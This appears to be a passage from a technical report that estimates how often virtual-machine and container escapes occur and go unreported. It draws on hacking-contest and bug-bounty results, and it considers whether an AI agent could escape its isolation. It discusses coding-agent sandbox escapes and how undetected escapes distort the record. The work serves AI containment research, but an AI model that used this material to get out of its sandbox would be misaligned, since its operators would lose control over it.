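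The sample came from one group, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls it small and potentially idiosyncratic. The article also points out that the study measures how often flaws become public, whereas critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often hostile governments secretly find the same flaws. Public disclosure is the right event to measure when estimating a reporting rate, but the study measures disclosure of flaws rather than of attacks.

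### Why estimates of rediscovery differ

A flaw that an attacker keeps secret can become public when someone else finds it, so the rate of rediscovery affects how long escapes can stay hidden. Herr and colleagues found a higher rate than RAND did. They collected 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. At least two independent parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

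These figures have been corrected. Soon after the first version came out, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, announced two mistakes in it. The original Chrome data had included both duplicates generated by Google's testing system and repeated reports from the same person. The corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

The remaining difference from RAND's 5.8% may arise because the two studies compared different groups. Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws to software makers with others who do the same, often with similar tools. RAND compared the flaws held by BUSBY, a private group, with those the public found. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who keep exploits private look for different flaws and use different methods, which would make overlap less likely. An attacker with a secret way out of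 a VM is more like BUSBY than like someone reporting bugs to Google, so RAND's lower rate is probably the better guide here.

Even the higher rate may be too low. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only between the first report and the public fix, because after that people have little reason to report the flaw again. For some open-source projects, this period may be as short as seven days. Records of duplicates were also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one of them.

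A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency provides a little evidence of how often others find a government's secret flaws. Herr and colleagues say the leak involved five serious flaws, one of which (20%) someone else had already found and used. They advise scepticism about that rate because nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

### The ESXi escapes disclosed in 2025

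The three VMware flaws that Broadcom fixed in March 2025 are a rare public case of attackers using VM escape exploits. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) credits Microsoft with reporting the flaws but gives no victims, dates or number of attacks. Someone building a table of escapes could record this case only as "probably at least one", with no year.

Evidence about the dates came nine months later from the toolkit that Huntress found while interrupting a break-in. The toolkit covered 155 builds of the hypervisor. According to Huntress' *The Great VM Escape*, file paths inside it contained the date February 19, 2024, and a supporting tool contained the date November 2, 2023. If the February date is right, somebody was working on the exploit 379 days before Broadcom's fix.

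This figure is uncertain. Huntress has only "moderate confidence" that the toolkit exploits the same three flaws. The dates come from folder names, which show when a developer probably started work, not when the exploit first succeeded or when anyone first used it. The tool from November 2023 contains no exploit. More than one group may also have used the toolkit, since it came with instructions in English although its developers apparently worked in Chinese, and Huntress thinks they may have meant to sell it. SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026) notes that Broadcom had shared nothing about the original attacks, so Huntress's evidence can't be matched with Broadcom's.

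By RAND's figures, about three quarters of BUSBY's exploits lasted longer than 18 months, so a year of secrecy would not be unusual. One flaw in the Linux virtualisation software KVM went unnoticed for 16 years. Known cases probably understate the typical period of secrecy, because exploits that stay secret longer are less likely to have been recorded.

Once a flaw is public, researchers can sometimes find out whether attackers used it earlier. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes a method that starts with disclosed flaws, identifies malicious files linked to them and searches old antivirus records for those files. Matches from before the disclosure date are probably zero-day attacks that nobody recognised at the time. The method can't find attacks through flaws that are still secret.

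### Estimating hidden cases from overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works for flaws in a program. Suppose one person finds 20 flaws, another independently finds 15, and 3 are on both lists. The first person found 3 of the second person's 15, or 20%. If that is also the share of *all* flaws that the first person found, then 20 flaws are 20% of the total, and the total is

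**20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100**

The two people have found 32 different flaws between them, so an estimated 68 are still hidden.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 2 flaws in common instead of 3, the total would be 150, and with 4 it would be 75. The estimate also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Herr and colleagues suggest that rediscovered flaws may be easier to find than others, and figures they obtained from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd are consistent with this. People rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws on the platform, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

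If some flaws are easier for everyone to find, the method underestimates the total. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws and 200 hard ones, and each of two people finds half of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. Each person finds 20 flaws. On average they share 5 easy flaws and 0.5 hard ones, so the estimate is 20 × 20 ÷ 5.5, or about 73, when the true total is 220. The estimate is too low because nearly all the shared flaws are easy ones, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

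The estimate can also be too high. If one person examines only the network code and the other only the storage code, they will find few of the same flaws even if the program has few left. RAND's low overlap between private and public finds could likewise mean either that software contains a great many flaws or that the two groups look in different places.

In principle, the method would work for escapes as well as flaws, with one list from hypervisor makers and another from security firms that investigate break-ins. But these organisations tell each other what they find, as Microsoft told Broadcom, so an escape that one reports will soon be on the other's list. The overlap would therefore be large however many escapes both had missed. An escape that leaves no trace cannot be on either list, so the estimate would not include it.

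### What silence is worth

The lower the reporting rate, the weaker the evidence that a boundary with no known escapes has had none. Suppose there have been five escapes and each independently had a 10% chance of becoming known. The chance that all five stayed hidden is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each had a 90% chance of becoming known, the chance that all five stayed hidden is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

| Chance that each escape becomes known | Chance that five escapes all stay hidden | Largest number of escapes with at least a 5% chance of all staying hidden |
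|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 28 |
| 50% | 3% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.001% | 1 |

Suppose an operator initially thinks five escapes and none are equally likely, and each escape has a 10% chance of being reported. The chance of no reports is 100% if there were no escapes and 59% if there were five. Seeing no reports should therefore lower the operator's probability of five escapes from 50% to 0.59 ÷ (1 + 0.59), or 37%. This is a small drop, although many people would find the lack of reports reassuring. If the reporting rate were 90%, the same lack of reports would practically rule out five escapes.

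These calculations treat the escapes as independent, but often they won't be. If one group uses the same exploit five times, a single discovery may expose all five attacks, and without it all five may stay hidden. In the extreme case where they always become known together, the chance that none is reported is 90% at the low reporting rate and 10% at the high one, compared with one in 100,000 at the high rate if they were independent. Even a high reporting rate is therefore much less reassuring if most of the escapes would have come from a few attackers.

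A lack of reported escapes is weaker evidence of safety for recent years than for earlier ones. Only a quarter of BUSBY's exploits had become public after about 1.5 years. If escape exploits behave similarly, most of those in use since the middle of 2025 would still be secret at the end of 2026, so "no known escapes in the past 18 months" would be weak evidence of safety. An operator can detect escapes sooner on its own machines by recording what its agents do and checking the records promptly, though AI laboratories have sometimes been late to notice what their own agents had done.

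### Bounds that assume nothing

When some outcomes are missing, a cautious approach is to calculate the answer twice, assuming first that all the missing cases went one way and then that they all went the other. For example, The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 flaws to particular kinds of attacker, including 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware. The vendors' share of the total is therefore between 20% (18 ÷ 90), if they exploited none of the 48 unattributed flaws, and 73% (66 ÷ 90), if they exploited all of them.

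The bounds are 53 percentage points apart because Google could not attribute 53% of the flaws. A larger tally would not narrow the gap if the proportions stayed the same. With 900 flaws, the bounds would still be 20% and 73%. Using only the 42 attributed flaws gives 18 ÷ 42, or 43%, but that estimate is right only if the other 48 are similar. Charrier and colleagues think that spyware vendors' growing secrecy makes their attacks harder to discover, so it is doubtful that they are.

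Bounds can be useful when few cases are missing. In RAND's data, 83 of 207 flaws were public and 24 were uncertain, so between 40% and 52% were public. If BUSBY withheld 30 more exploits of unknown status, the range widens to 35–58%.

Far more data is missing for escapes. Suppose there were 100 break-ins in which an attacker took over a VM and tried to get out. Investigators establish the outcome in 40 of them and find 2 escapes. The escape rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 2% to 62%, which is consistent with both optimistic and pessimistic views. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the other 60 cases. If their escape rate is at most three times the 5% in the known cases, they contain no more than 9 escapes, and the upper bound falls to 11%. That assumption may be reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

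Even the range from 2% to 62% covers only detected break-ins. If another 100 went unnoticed, the bounds for all 200 would be 1% and 81%. The known cases give a minimum for the total number of escapes, but the maximum depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows.

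## What do hacking contests and bounty programmes measure?

Pwn2Own, the best-known hacking contest, began in 2007 and is run by the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company Trend Micro that pays researchers for flaws. Contestants attack current products in front of the organisers, and the spring contest includes VMs and containers. The organisers report failures as well as successes, so readers can calculate a success rate for escapes, but that rate depends partly on the rules, which affect who attempts an escape and what counts as a failure.

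### How Pwn2Own works

The organisers choose the targets and set a prize for each, sometimes with money from a product's maker. Amazon co-sponsored the May 2026 contest in Berlin, and its sponsorship paid for a larger prize for breaking Firecracker, its own microVM program (Childs 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). The contest produces no data on products the organisers leave off the list. The 2025 list included VMware Workstation and Oracle VirtualBox, two VM programs for ordinary computers (Childs 2025, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category*). One team broke VirtualBox that year, according to STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, but neither program was a target in 2026.

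Contestants find flaws and write their exploits at home, then register for particular targets. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) required them to register for the Berlin contest a week ahead, attend in person and live outside countries under US embargo. Amazon's employees could not enter, which ruled out the people who probably know Firecracker best. Winners must hand over a working exploit with a written explanation, and the maker then has 90 days to issue a fix before the ZDI publishes the details. Spies and criminals who want to keep using an exploit therefore have a strong reason not to enter.

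The targets run the latest patched software, normally in its default configuration, and the full prize is only for flaws that neither the maker nor the organisers know about. The contest therefore tests zero-day attacks on up-to-date machines, and the results don't show how much easier it would be to break into machines with known flaws.

Each contestant gets three tries of up to ten minutes, all within half an hour. An exploit that works one time in ten has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.9³), so it would usually count as a failure. An attacker with a week could still use it to escape, as long as failed tries didn't permanently crash the machine or alert anyone.

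If several contestants register for the same target, a random draw decides the order of their attempts. The first to succeed gets the full prize, and later winners get less. In Berlin, five teams took full control of Windows 11 from an ordinary user account and earned $30,000, $15,000, $15,000, $7,500 and $7,500. The average was $15,000, half the advertised prize. Contestants who expect a crowd at one target may choose another, so the number of entries depends partly on their guesses about each other.

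The draw also makes the lowest payments misleading as prices for exploits. The fourth winner against Red Hat's version of Linux received $5,000. The organisers held the draw the day before the contest, after contestants had done the work, so $5,000 was what someone would accept for a finished exploit, and it might not have persuaded anyone to start on one.

Entries also earn less if they use a flaw that someone has already reported or that an earlier contestant has used. The organisers call these entries "collisions". In Berlin, 10 of the 36 successful exploits were collisions, seven entirely and three in part. This 28% is higher than the rediscovery rate Herr and colleagues found in browsers and other software, though a contest that sends many people to the same new products at once ought to produce more collisions. All four successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude products were collisions,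 while none of those on hypervisors or container software were. Some collisions used flaws the maker already knew about, so a "fully patched" product can still contain a known flaw.

### The Berlin results

The schedule in Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, listed 49 entries. These were the prizes and results for the main VM and container targets:

| Target | Boundary | Prize | Attempts | Result |
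|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Hyper-V Client | VM | $250,000 | 0 | None |
| VMware ESXi | VM | $150,000, plus $50,000 for also running code in another VM on the same host | 2 | One success ($200,000), one failure |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | $100,000 | 0 | None |
| Docker Engine | Container | $60,000 | 0 | None |
| containerd | Container | $60,000 | 0 | None |
| KVM | VM | $50,000, plus the same $50,000 add-on | 0 | None |
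| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Container | $50,000 | 3 | Two successes ($50,000 and $25,000), one failure |

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use Nvidia's graphics chips. A researcher from IBM escaped through it on the first day for the full prize, and a team from Interrupt Labs failed later that day. Childs reported another success on the second day, which earned half as much because it came in the second round. On the last day, Giuseppe Calì of Summoning Team could not get an ESXi exploit working in time, while Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs succeeded and also reached a second VM, according to Childs.

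Over the three days of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, contestants earned $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days. Eight attempts failed, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists them by target. Contestants withdrew another five entries.

Even the overall success rate has several valid definitions. Of the 44 attempts that took place, 36 worked, or 82%. Counting the five withdrawals as failures lowers the rate to 73%. If only exploits made entirely of new flaws count as successes, the rate is 26 in 44, or 59%.

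Most contestants weren't trying to escape from a VM or container. Of the 49 entries, 27 targeted AI products, although no prize for these was above $50,000, and two targeted hypervisors, which had prizes of up to $250,000. Contestants presumably thought the AI products were easier to hack, and some were new to the contest.

In the coding-agent category, contestants had to act outside the agent's intended sandbox and permissions, and 10 of the 11 attempts on OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude products and Cursor succeeded. In these attacks, an outsider supplied something like a malicious web page or code repository and exploited a flaw in the agent's software. The rules excluded attacks that only persuaded the model to misbehave. The results are therefore evidence about how well these products protect their users from outside attackers, but they provide little evidence about whether a model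 could escape a VM if it tried.

Browser results are just as specific to the product. Chrome and Microsoft Edge share most of their code, and the prize for escaping either browser's sandbox was $175,000. One contestant escaped from Edge, and nobody tried Chrome. Trend Micro traced the Edge flaws to features that Microsoft had added to the shared code, so the result can't be applied to Chrome.

### Why "1 in 2" is not ESXi's success rate

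One of the two ESXi attempts succeeded, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. More attempts would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix the larger problem, which is that teams register only when they think they already have a working exploit.

Suppose 30 teams each spend two months looking for a way out of a hypervisor, and three find one. One of the three sells its exploit privately. The other two enter the contest, where one exploit works and the other fails. The contest record shows a success rate of 50%, but 10% of the teams that looked for a way out found one.

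Now suppose the hypervisor is much weaker, and 15 of the 30 teams find a way out. Twelve sell their exploits privately or keep them for later, one can't get a place in the contest, and two enter, of which one again succeeds on stage. The contest record is the same as before, although half the teams found a way out.

An operator planning to put an AI agent in a VM wants to know how likely a capable attacker is to find an exploit with a given amount of work. The contest measures how often an exploit that a team has already prepared works within half an hour. The two are related, because a hypervisor with good defences can make exploits unreliable as well as hard to find. But the operator can't work out the chance of finding an exploit from the contest's success rate without knowing how many teams looked for one and gave up.

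### Why "no attempt" is not survival

Nobody attacked Hyper-V, Firecracker, Docker Engine, containerd or KVM on stage in Berlin. Perhaps nobody had an exploit for any of them, or perhaps people who had one didn't try to enter, or tried and couldn't.

Nobody tried to exploit Docker at the 2026 contest, but that is weak evidence that it had become secure, because contestants had escaped from it in 2024 and from Docker Desktop, a related product, in 2025. The lack of entries may be due to a rule that the first flaw an exploit uses must be in the registered target. An escape from a container through a flaw in the host's kernel might not have qualified. Contestants did bring six entries against the kernel of Red Hat's Linux, for a top prize of only $20,000. Five went ahead, and four of those worked.

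KVM is an even clearer case. Nobody tried to win $50,000 by attacking it in May. *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* reports that by July Google had paid $250,000 for an escape from KVM through a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel for 16 years.

The organisers turned away people with exploits for the first time in the contest's history. In the last 72 hours before registration closed, the ZDI received close to 100 entries, far more than it could test live in three days. Childs attributed the increase to researchers who used AI tools to find flaws and write the registration documents, according to Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026). By one unverified count, the organisers rejected more than 150 researchers, about three times the number of entries on the schedule.

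Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that one group, xchglabs, had 86 flaws ready, including some in Docker and KVM. A flaw may not lead to a working escape, and nobody has shown that these would have succeeded at the contest. Still, the case shows that researchers can have found flaws in a product even when the contest results list none.

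Rejected entries also affected accepted ones. A researcher known as ggwhyp, who couldn't get a place, reported a Firefox flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it shortly before the contest. Childs said the fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries". Two of the three scheduled Firefox entries were withdrawn and the third failed. The results make Firefox look strong that week, even though several people had found ways to attack it.

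The zeros are weak evidence of strong isolation. Hyper-V had the largest prize of any target, and anyone with an exploit for it could have registered weeks before the rush. Nobody did, which suggests that such exploits were scarcer than exploits for AI products, or that their owners could sell them for more elsewhere, for instance to the brokers who have advertised up to $500,000 for a hypervisor escape. The evidence would be considerably stronger if ten good teams had attacked Hyper-V and failed.

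The organisers responded to the crowding in Berlin by restricting entry. For the October 2026 contest in Ireland, they required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) over their lifetime, with up to ten exceptions for newcomers (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). They also limited each contestant to five entries and the contest to 80. Because most contestants would have a record of success, the success rate could rise without any product becoming less secure. None of the targets in Ireland was a hypervisor or a container program, so comparing escape rates before and after the change will require results from another contest.

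### How China's withdrawal changed the record

The first VM escapes at Pwn2Own date from around 2017, when Chinese teams dominated the contest. Childs recalled one as the best demonstration he had seen. A member of a Chinese team typed an address into a browser on a fully updated Windows machine, and the exploit went from guest to host without further input. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that after the organisers introduced an overall title in 2016, Chinese companies won it at every contest until they stopped attending.

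In 2017, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, argued publicly that flaws found by Chinese experts should stay in China. No Chinese teams competed at Pwn2Own the next year, and China started its own contest, the Tianfu Cup. A 2018 regulation required contestants in China to report their finds to the government first. Laws that took effect in 2021 extended this duty to flaws researchers find in their ordinary work, with a deadline of 48 hours.

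Chinese researchers kept breaking hypervisors at the Tianfu Cup. On November 17, 2019, a member of Qihoo's 360Vulcan team escaped from ESXi in 24 seconds and won $200,000 (Kovacs, *VMware Patches ESXi Vulnerability That Earned Hacker $200,000*). Security Affairs reported that another Qihoo team earned $180,000 for an ESXi escape the following year, when contestants also broke Docker. VMware later fixed flaws affecting ESXi that contestants had demonstrated at the 2021 and 2023 events.

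No one broke ESXi at Pwn2Own until May 2025, five and a half years after a Chinese team had broken it on stage at another contest. Anyone who followed only Pwn2Own would have thought ESXi unbroken throughout that time. The first success there came so late because the people who had been breaking ESXi were competing elsewhere, not because ESXi suddenly became weaker in 2025.

Outsiders could learn more about what happened at the early Tianfu Cup contests than at later ones. VMware's staff attended in 2019 and 2020 and received the details of the 2019 escape straight after the demonstration. After the 2023 contest, the makers' fixes were public, but Esage (2024), in *VMware Critical Security Advisory for ESXi, Workstation, Fusion hypervisors*, found no technical account of the flaws.

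The Tianfu Cup did not take place in 2024 or 2025. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* notes that it returned on January 29–30, 2026, with little public information. VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that the Ministry of Public Security oversaw it, that ESXi was among the targets and that no results appeared. The prize pool was about $140,000, less than the single prize for the ESXi escape in 2019. If those figures are right, the prizes no longer give much idea of what the exploits are worth, because contestants may have had reasons other than money to take part.

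Some flaws found at the Tianfu Cup probably reached government hackers. In 2019, Google reported that a flaw from the first contest closely resembled one used against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. In leaked chat records, employees of the Chinese security firm i-Soon discussed asking the ministry for zero-days from the contest. An escape demonstrated there in 2026 could therefore be in use without appearing in any public record.

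### Bounties that stay open

A bounty programme avoids some of a contest's problems because researchers can submit a flaw when they are ready. Google started one for KVM, called kvmCTF, in June 2024. Participants reserve time on a machine that runs a single VM and try to attack the host from inside it. They must use a zero-day in the part of KVM that belongs to the host's kernel. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) lists these rewards:

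| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the VM | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen place in memory | $100,000 |
| Reading from any chosen place in memory | $50,000 |
| Writing to memory near a particular location | $50,000 |
| Crashing or disabling the host | $20,000 |
| Reading memory near a particular location | $10,000 |

Google's payment scale rewards partial progress. At Pwn2Own, a contestant who can read the host's memory but can't run code on it fails. Under Google's rules, the same result earns $10,000 or $50,000 and is recorded as a weakness in the boundary. Accepted reports at the lower levels could in principle give an early sign that escapes are becoming easier.

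Google's reward also helps to explain why nobody attacked KVM in Berlin, since a sensible researcher with a KVM escape would have skipped the contest and gone to Google. For a full escape, Google offered five times the basic Pwn2Own prize and two and a half times the prize with the add-on. Contestants can't collect both by reporting to Google first, because Pwn2Own reserves its full prize for flaws that the maker doesn't know about.

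Hyunwoo Kim, who won $5,000 for the Red Hat exploit in Berlin, later said that an exploit used in kvmCTF was based on the 16-year-old KVM flaw, according to Linux Pro Magazine. The difference between the $5,000 prize and kvmCTF's $250,000 reward partly reflects how difficult the two exploits were, but also the contest draw, the number of rivals and how much each buyer wanted that kind of flaw.

Schechter's method for setting a lower bound on the cost of breaking a product requires a standing reward that nobody claims, and kvmCTF comes closer to this than a three-day contest does. The bound would still be doubtful. At launch, Dark Reading reported that Google would pay only for the first successful submission and would exclude flaws in QEMU, a program that commonly supplies the simulated devices in a KVM guest. Attackers can still use flaws that these rules exclude. The flaw behind the 2026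 escape was also in the kernel long before the offer opened. While the reward went unclaimed, one could infer at most that nobody both had a qualifying exploit and wanted to sell it to Google.

As with other bounty programmes, people who find nothing don't appear in kvmCTF's record. If Google published the reservations for its test machine, they could serve as a rough count of attempts, but they would still omit everyone who gave up before booking time.

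### What a win establishes

A successful contest entry is excellent evidence that an escape was possible, because the organisers know the product and its version, watch the exploit work, and check whether the flaws are new. A successful entry on May 16, 2026 showed that a skilled person could escape from an up-to-date ESXi host.

The prize also gives a rough ceiling on the price of an escape. STAR Labs handed over its ESXi exploit for $200,000, so a buyer offering the team the same terms could have bought one for about that much. The ceiling is rough because contestants also compete for titles and publicity, which a secret buyer can't provide, so a criminal might have to pay more. It also applies only to that version of ESXi at that time, because VMware will fix the flaw.

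The prize doesn't put an upper limit on the labour required. STAR Labs may have spent more than $200,000 on salaries and counted the excess as advertising, or the exploit may have taken two weeks. Nguyen had also broken ESXi at the 2025 contest. The second exploit could have taken much less work than the first because he already knew the product, and two wins by the same person don't show how many other people could do it.

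Contests are arguably still the best public sample of expert attempts to break isolation. Contestants are among the most capable people in the field, the products are current, and the prizes are large enough to justify months of work. Unlike criminals, contestants have no reason to hide a success, and the organisers publish the name of anyone who fails on stage. Contests are therefore much better evidence of what experts can do than a count of the escapes that criminals were caught making.

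This defence works best for exploits demonstrated at contests. It doesn't account for how many people looked for an exploit and gave up, or for targets that nobody chose. Those omissions matter more than the quality of the contestants when estimating how long a boundary would hold against a determined attacker.

The results also become harder to treat as a record of human skill each year. Trend Micro found that all but a few teams in Berlin had used AI agents to look for flaws or develop exploits. Differences between the 2017 and 2026 results therefore reflect changes in both the products and the contestants' tools, and comparing an AI agent with the 2026 contestants partly means comparing it with other AI agents.

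The organisers could easily remove some of this uncertainty. Winners already have to submit a long written explanation that covers each flaw, the steps of the exploit and the exact version of the product. Under the Berlin rules, they don't have to say how many hours the work took, how much of it an AI agent did or which other targets the team tried first. If everyone who registered reported this, including those who failed or withdrew, an attempt at Pwn2Own would be close to a directed test.

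## What does a long record without escapes show?

The Berlin results covered three days, and nobody attempted several of the targets. Some boundaries have gone ten years or more with few or no known escapes. That is better evidence, but a long record has its own distortions, because products, flaws and attackers drop out of it for reasons related to how secure the boundary is.

### What drops out of the record

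Survivorship bias is selection bias that occurs when cases leave the sample because of how they turned out. It affects products when users abandon the ones that fail. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes an escape from vm2, a library for running untrusted JavaScript, that the company found with AI tools. The maintainer fixed the flaw quickly, but GitLab advised against using vm2 for truly untrusted code because escapes kept recurring. If developers follow this advice, the sandboxes that remain in use will have a better average record, even though none has become stronger.

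Suppose developers release 100 sandboxes. Fifty are weak, with a 40% chance each year of a public escape, and fifty are strong, with a 5% chance. Users drop a sandbox after its first escape. After three years, about 11 weak and 43 strong sandboxes remain, none with an escape on record. Their average chance of an escape in the fourth year is 12%, compared with 22.5% for a new sandbox, so surviving three years is some evidence of lower risk. But anyone who used the survivors' record as a base rate would estimate the risk at zero, which is too low for the survivors and even further off for a new sandbox.

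Real users are usually more forgiving than in the example, so the bias is weaker. VMware ESXi and vm2 are both still widely used after several public escapes.

Flaws also leave the sample, because developers fix the ones that people find. Suppose a hypervisor starts with 80 flaws of a kind that researchers know how to look for and 20 of a kind that they mostly overlook. Years of searching uncover 90% of the familiar flaws and 5% of the unfamiliar ones, so developers fix 73 flaws, only one of them unfamiliar. Of the 27 left, 19 are unfamiliar. Judging by the list of past flaws would therefore overestimate the danger from attackers who search in the usual ways, since most of what they could find has been fixed, and underestimate the danger from anyone who searches differently.

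Failed attacks and undetected successes are also missing from the record. Leaving out the failures makes a boundary look weaker than it is, and leaving out the undetected successes makes it look stronger, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

### How long flaws stay in code

Flaws can stay in a program unnoticed for years. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. The first version in the study already contained 87 of the flaws (62%), even though it came out after an extensive security audit. Half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to be found. The true median is probably longer, because the calculation leaves out flaws still undiscovered at the end of the study.

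*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates lifetimes for more than 5,400 flaws in 11 open-source projects. The method is too imprecise for individual flaws (its errors have a standard deviation of over two years), but it works well for averages. Flaws stayed in the code for an average of 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was 758 days for Chromium (the code behind the Chrome browser), 1,733 for the Linux kernel (which includes KVM) and 1,744 for QEMU. These lifetimes start when a developer adds the flawed code, unlike RAND's lifetimes of secret exploits, which start after somebody has found the flaw.

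Flaw lifetimes give a rough idea of how many undiscovered flaws a program contains when it looks clean. If flaws enter the code about as fast as developers fix them, the average number present equals the number fixed per year multiplied by the average lifetime in years. A hypervisor with four fixes a year and the Linux kernel's average flaw lifetime of 4.7 years would at any moment contain about 19 flaws that somebody will later find, plus any that nobody ever finds. One year without a reported flaw would hardly change that estimate.

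A flaw that has gone unnoticed for ten years isn't necessarily much harder to find than a new one. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of flaws roughly follow an exponential distribution up to about 5,000 days. Under that distribution, the chance of discovery in the next year doesn't depend on the flaw's age. Given the average lifetime of flaws in the Linux kernel, that chance is about 19%. If the flaws that survive early searches were much harder to find, the chance should fall with age. But the data include only flaws that people eventually found, so the hardest ones may be missing.

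### What zero escapes can rule out

Suppose attackers make *n* independent attempts on a boundary, each with the same chance *p* of success, and all of them fail. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high success rate would make such a clean run very unlikely, so we can look for the rate at which its probability falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.3%. The true rate may be zero, but 1,000 failures don't exclude a rate of 0.2%.

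| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of an escape in the next 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

Nobody attacked Hyper-V in Berlin, so on that evidence it belongs in the top row. Ordinary runs, such as the trillions Firecracker handles each month, don't count as escape attempts, and 1,000 tries of the same mistaken idea count for little more than one.

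Often the number of attempts is unknown, and an analyst knows only how long a boundary has gone without a known escape. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, analysed the equivalent problem for safety-critical software, such as the programs that control aircraft. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and an observer with no other information. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without failure is then

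**t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

After ten clean years, the chance of one more is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, while the chance of ten more is only 50%.

The rule of three gives a more pessimistic estimate for the same record. Its upper bound is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 escapes a year, which implies a 74% chance of an eleventh year without escapes. The two results are compatible because 91% is a best guess, while 74% is near the lowest chance consistent with the record.

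An observer who wants more confidence than the record supports needs other reasons for it. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours (114 years) but can test for only a thousand (six weeks). That person must essentially believe the million-hour figure before the test begins. A mathematical proof about the design could justify some of that belief, but they note that such a proof applies to a formal description of the product, not to the product itself.

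In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out how much testing the strictest reliability requirements would take. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it failed once would take about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

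Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't avoid the problem. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and Butler and Finelli calculated that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Companies that run AI agents might accept a much less demanding target. To show that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, they would need 3 million attempts without a success. Many of the container tests by Marchand and colleagues cost roughly a dollar each. At that price, the attempts would cost $3 million, which a large laboratory can afford. But failed one-dollar attempts are poor evidence about what an attacker could do with more money. One successful search for an escape in 2026 cost about $700 in model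 fees, and 3 million attempts at that price would cost $2.1 billion.

### Why attackers break the assumption

The rule of three, Littlewood and Strigini's formula and Butler and Finelli's test times all assume that future trials will resemble past ones. This assumption often holds for ordinary use, because customers do much the same things from one year to the next. Littlewood and Strigini warn, however, that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knows how to work out a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

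An attacker chooses inputs that customers would almost never produce. Suppose one input in a billion lets a program out of its sandbox. A test with a million random inputs would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw. An attacker who has found the flaw by reading the code can send the right input on the first attempt.

Rare faults like this are common in real software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Customers can ignore such a fault, but an attacker who knows about it may be able to trigger it at will.

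The success rate doesn't stay constant either. Attempts fail until somebody finds a usable flaw. Once an attacker has a working exploit, most attempts succeed until the operator installs a fix. Ten years at 0% followed by a month at 90% averages less than 1%, which is wrong for both periods.

Failed attempts do support a bound if they come from the attacker being assessed. If an AI model with a fixed budget makes 1,000 independent attempts to escape one configuration and fails every time, the 0.3% bound applies to further attempts by that model with that budget, but not to attempts by a more capable model.

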